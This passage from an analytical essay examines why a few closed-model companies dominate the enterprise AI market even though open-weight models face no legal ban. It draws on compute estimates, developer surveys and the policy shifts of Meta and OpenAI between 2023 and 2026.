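The figures are approximate. Menlo Ventures' *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) combines a survey of about 500 American decision-makers with the firm's own model of the market, and Menlo gains if Anthropic looks successful. Even so, the former leader lost half its share in two years, so it was not running a stable cartel. Anthropic's lead may not be secure either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's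 rapid revenue growth.

Computing capacity is harder to compare because AI companies rent much of it from one another and from cloud providers and seldom disclose how much they use. Epoch's estimates of the computing used to train individual models give a partial picture.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training operations | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
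| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with roughly 1/86 of the computing, and came close to GPT-5 with about 1/11. Epoch labels its estimates for the two closed models speculative, so these ratios could be far off. They still suggest that matching a leading model half a year later takes much less computing than building it first. Some of the saving may come from distillation, in which case the later developers depend on the companies they are competing with.

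If this pattern lasts, only a few very rich companies will build the best models, as Altman told the Senate in 2023, but many others will be able to build the next best. Money alone does not guarantee a leading model, though. Meta spent heavily on its AI laboratory, but its recent models still fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

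### The law and other causes

No law in the European Union or the United States banned open weights, or required a licence to publish them, between 2023 and early December 2026. The EU's AI Act came closest, since its heaviest duties apply to open models too. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban" on Chinese models "and declined it".

Restrictions on open weights therefore cannot explain why three companies took most of the business market. The cost of training better explains why so few companies are at the frontier, but it does not explain why businesses buy so little from the open developers close behind.

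Open models are harder to put into production, which partly explains how they have fared in the market. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. Developers named the cost of computing (27 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and the complexity of deployment (23 percent) as difficulties, while only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. A company that buys access to a closed model such as Claude leaves most of the work of running and maintaining it to Anthropic.

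Businesses also rarely change supplier. Menlo found in 2025 that only 11 percent of teams had switched in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same company. Some customers need the best models. A law firm may pay a lot for better performance, though a shop that needs to sort customer emails will not. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of Kimi K3 on tests of expert office work, and that closed models were much better at finding several facts in very long documents.

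Other kinds of law may have played a small part. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg complained that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, but he did not name the rules. American developers of closed models work under the same restrictions, so the restrictions could more easily explain a Chinese advantage in open models than OpenAI's or Anthropic's advantage over Meta.

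The result looks partly like LeCun's forecast. Most of the leading closed-model companies are on the American West Coast, and most of the leading open-model companies are in China. This happened without the restrictions that he expected to cause it. The control is also weaker than he feared, because Moonshot cannot take Kimi K3 away from a company that has downloaded it, and that company depends on Moonshot only for the next version.

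### Whether the critics prevented a ban

LeCun and his allies could answer that open models survived because people fought for them. If so, the lack of a ban would show that their campaign worked, and the forecast would remain untested because its condition was never met.

The best evidence for this view comes from the details of particular laws. For example, California's legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in SB 1047 after critics objected, and France, encouraged by Mistral, resisted binding EU rules. The White House framework of August 2026, which left released open models alone, also came a few weeks after Nvidia's open letter.

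But others were pushing in that direction too. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom's reason for vetoing it was different from the critics'. In 2024 the Commerce Department decided not to restrict open weights because it lacked evidence for doing so. By 2026 David Sacks was advising the White House, which might have rejected a ban even without any letter.

The campaign probably made some laws easier on open developers. There is much less reason to think it stopped a general ban, because none is known to have come close to passing in Brussels, Washington or Sacramento. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters would have taken a ban as proof that the large companies had captured the government, and can take its absence as proof that they exposed the attempt in time.

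### Meta's changes of policy

If commercial interest shapes closed developers' claims about safety, it should also shape open developers' claims about openness. Meta is the best test case because it was the richest company giving its models away in 2023 and has since changed its policy twice.

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He added that releasing Llama did not "undercut" Meta's revenue, as it would a closed developer's, because Meta did not sell access to its models. But he said on a podcast that it might become unsafe to publish models if their capabilities changed significantly.

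Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes a July 2025 post in which Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which Epoch's data list as available only through Meta's own service.

Zuckerberg changed direction again on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer with one graphics card. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, describes its licence as permissive. In the essay he published that day, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon" and opposed restrictions on foreign ones. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk others were discussing.

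Meta kept the promise in October, but not with its best model. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls its most capable models. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's paid services, and the Full version was for subscribers to its coding tool, according to *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Three days later Meta published the weights of an older 816-billion-parameter model as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence lets "many developers" use it for free, which implies that some must pay.

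Zuckerberg's 2024 argument explains much of this. Meta could give away its best model without losing sales when it wasn't selling access to its models, but by October 2026 it was selling both model access and a coding tool. Its caution in 2025 could have been sincere, since Zuckerberg had stated the exception in advance. But Meta gave safety as a reason to keep models closed just as it was trying to build a model that could compete with OpenAI's, and critics treat similar timing by OpenAI as proof of bad faith.

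The return to openness also had commercial advantages. Nolan suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum and stand out from its competitors. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) noted that businesses were worried about rising AI bills and growing more interested in open models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg also wanted looser rules on distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Looser rules would most help companies that are behind, by letting them learn from their competitors' models.

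LeCun left Meta between the two changes of policy. In November 2025 he announced that he would start his own company. That company, AMI Labs, pursues his alternative to language models, so a disagreement about research explains his departure at least as well as one about openness. His support for open models does not seem to have depended on his employer, since he kept defending them after he left.

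### OpenAI's open models

OpenAI, which the critics had accused of trying to suppress open models, released two of its own on 5 August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Epoch's data list both as free of restrictions on use. No law required OpenAI to release them, and the release strengthened the market for open models.

But the models OpenAI gave away were well behind its best. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 9 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index. That gap is slightly larger than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. Gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open models, scored about the same as o3-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

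Google similarly sells access to Gemini and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Some Chinese developers also keep some models closed. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service, although Alibaba has published many other Qwen models. Moonshot went further by publishing Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, each among the best open models at its release.
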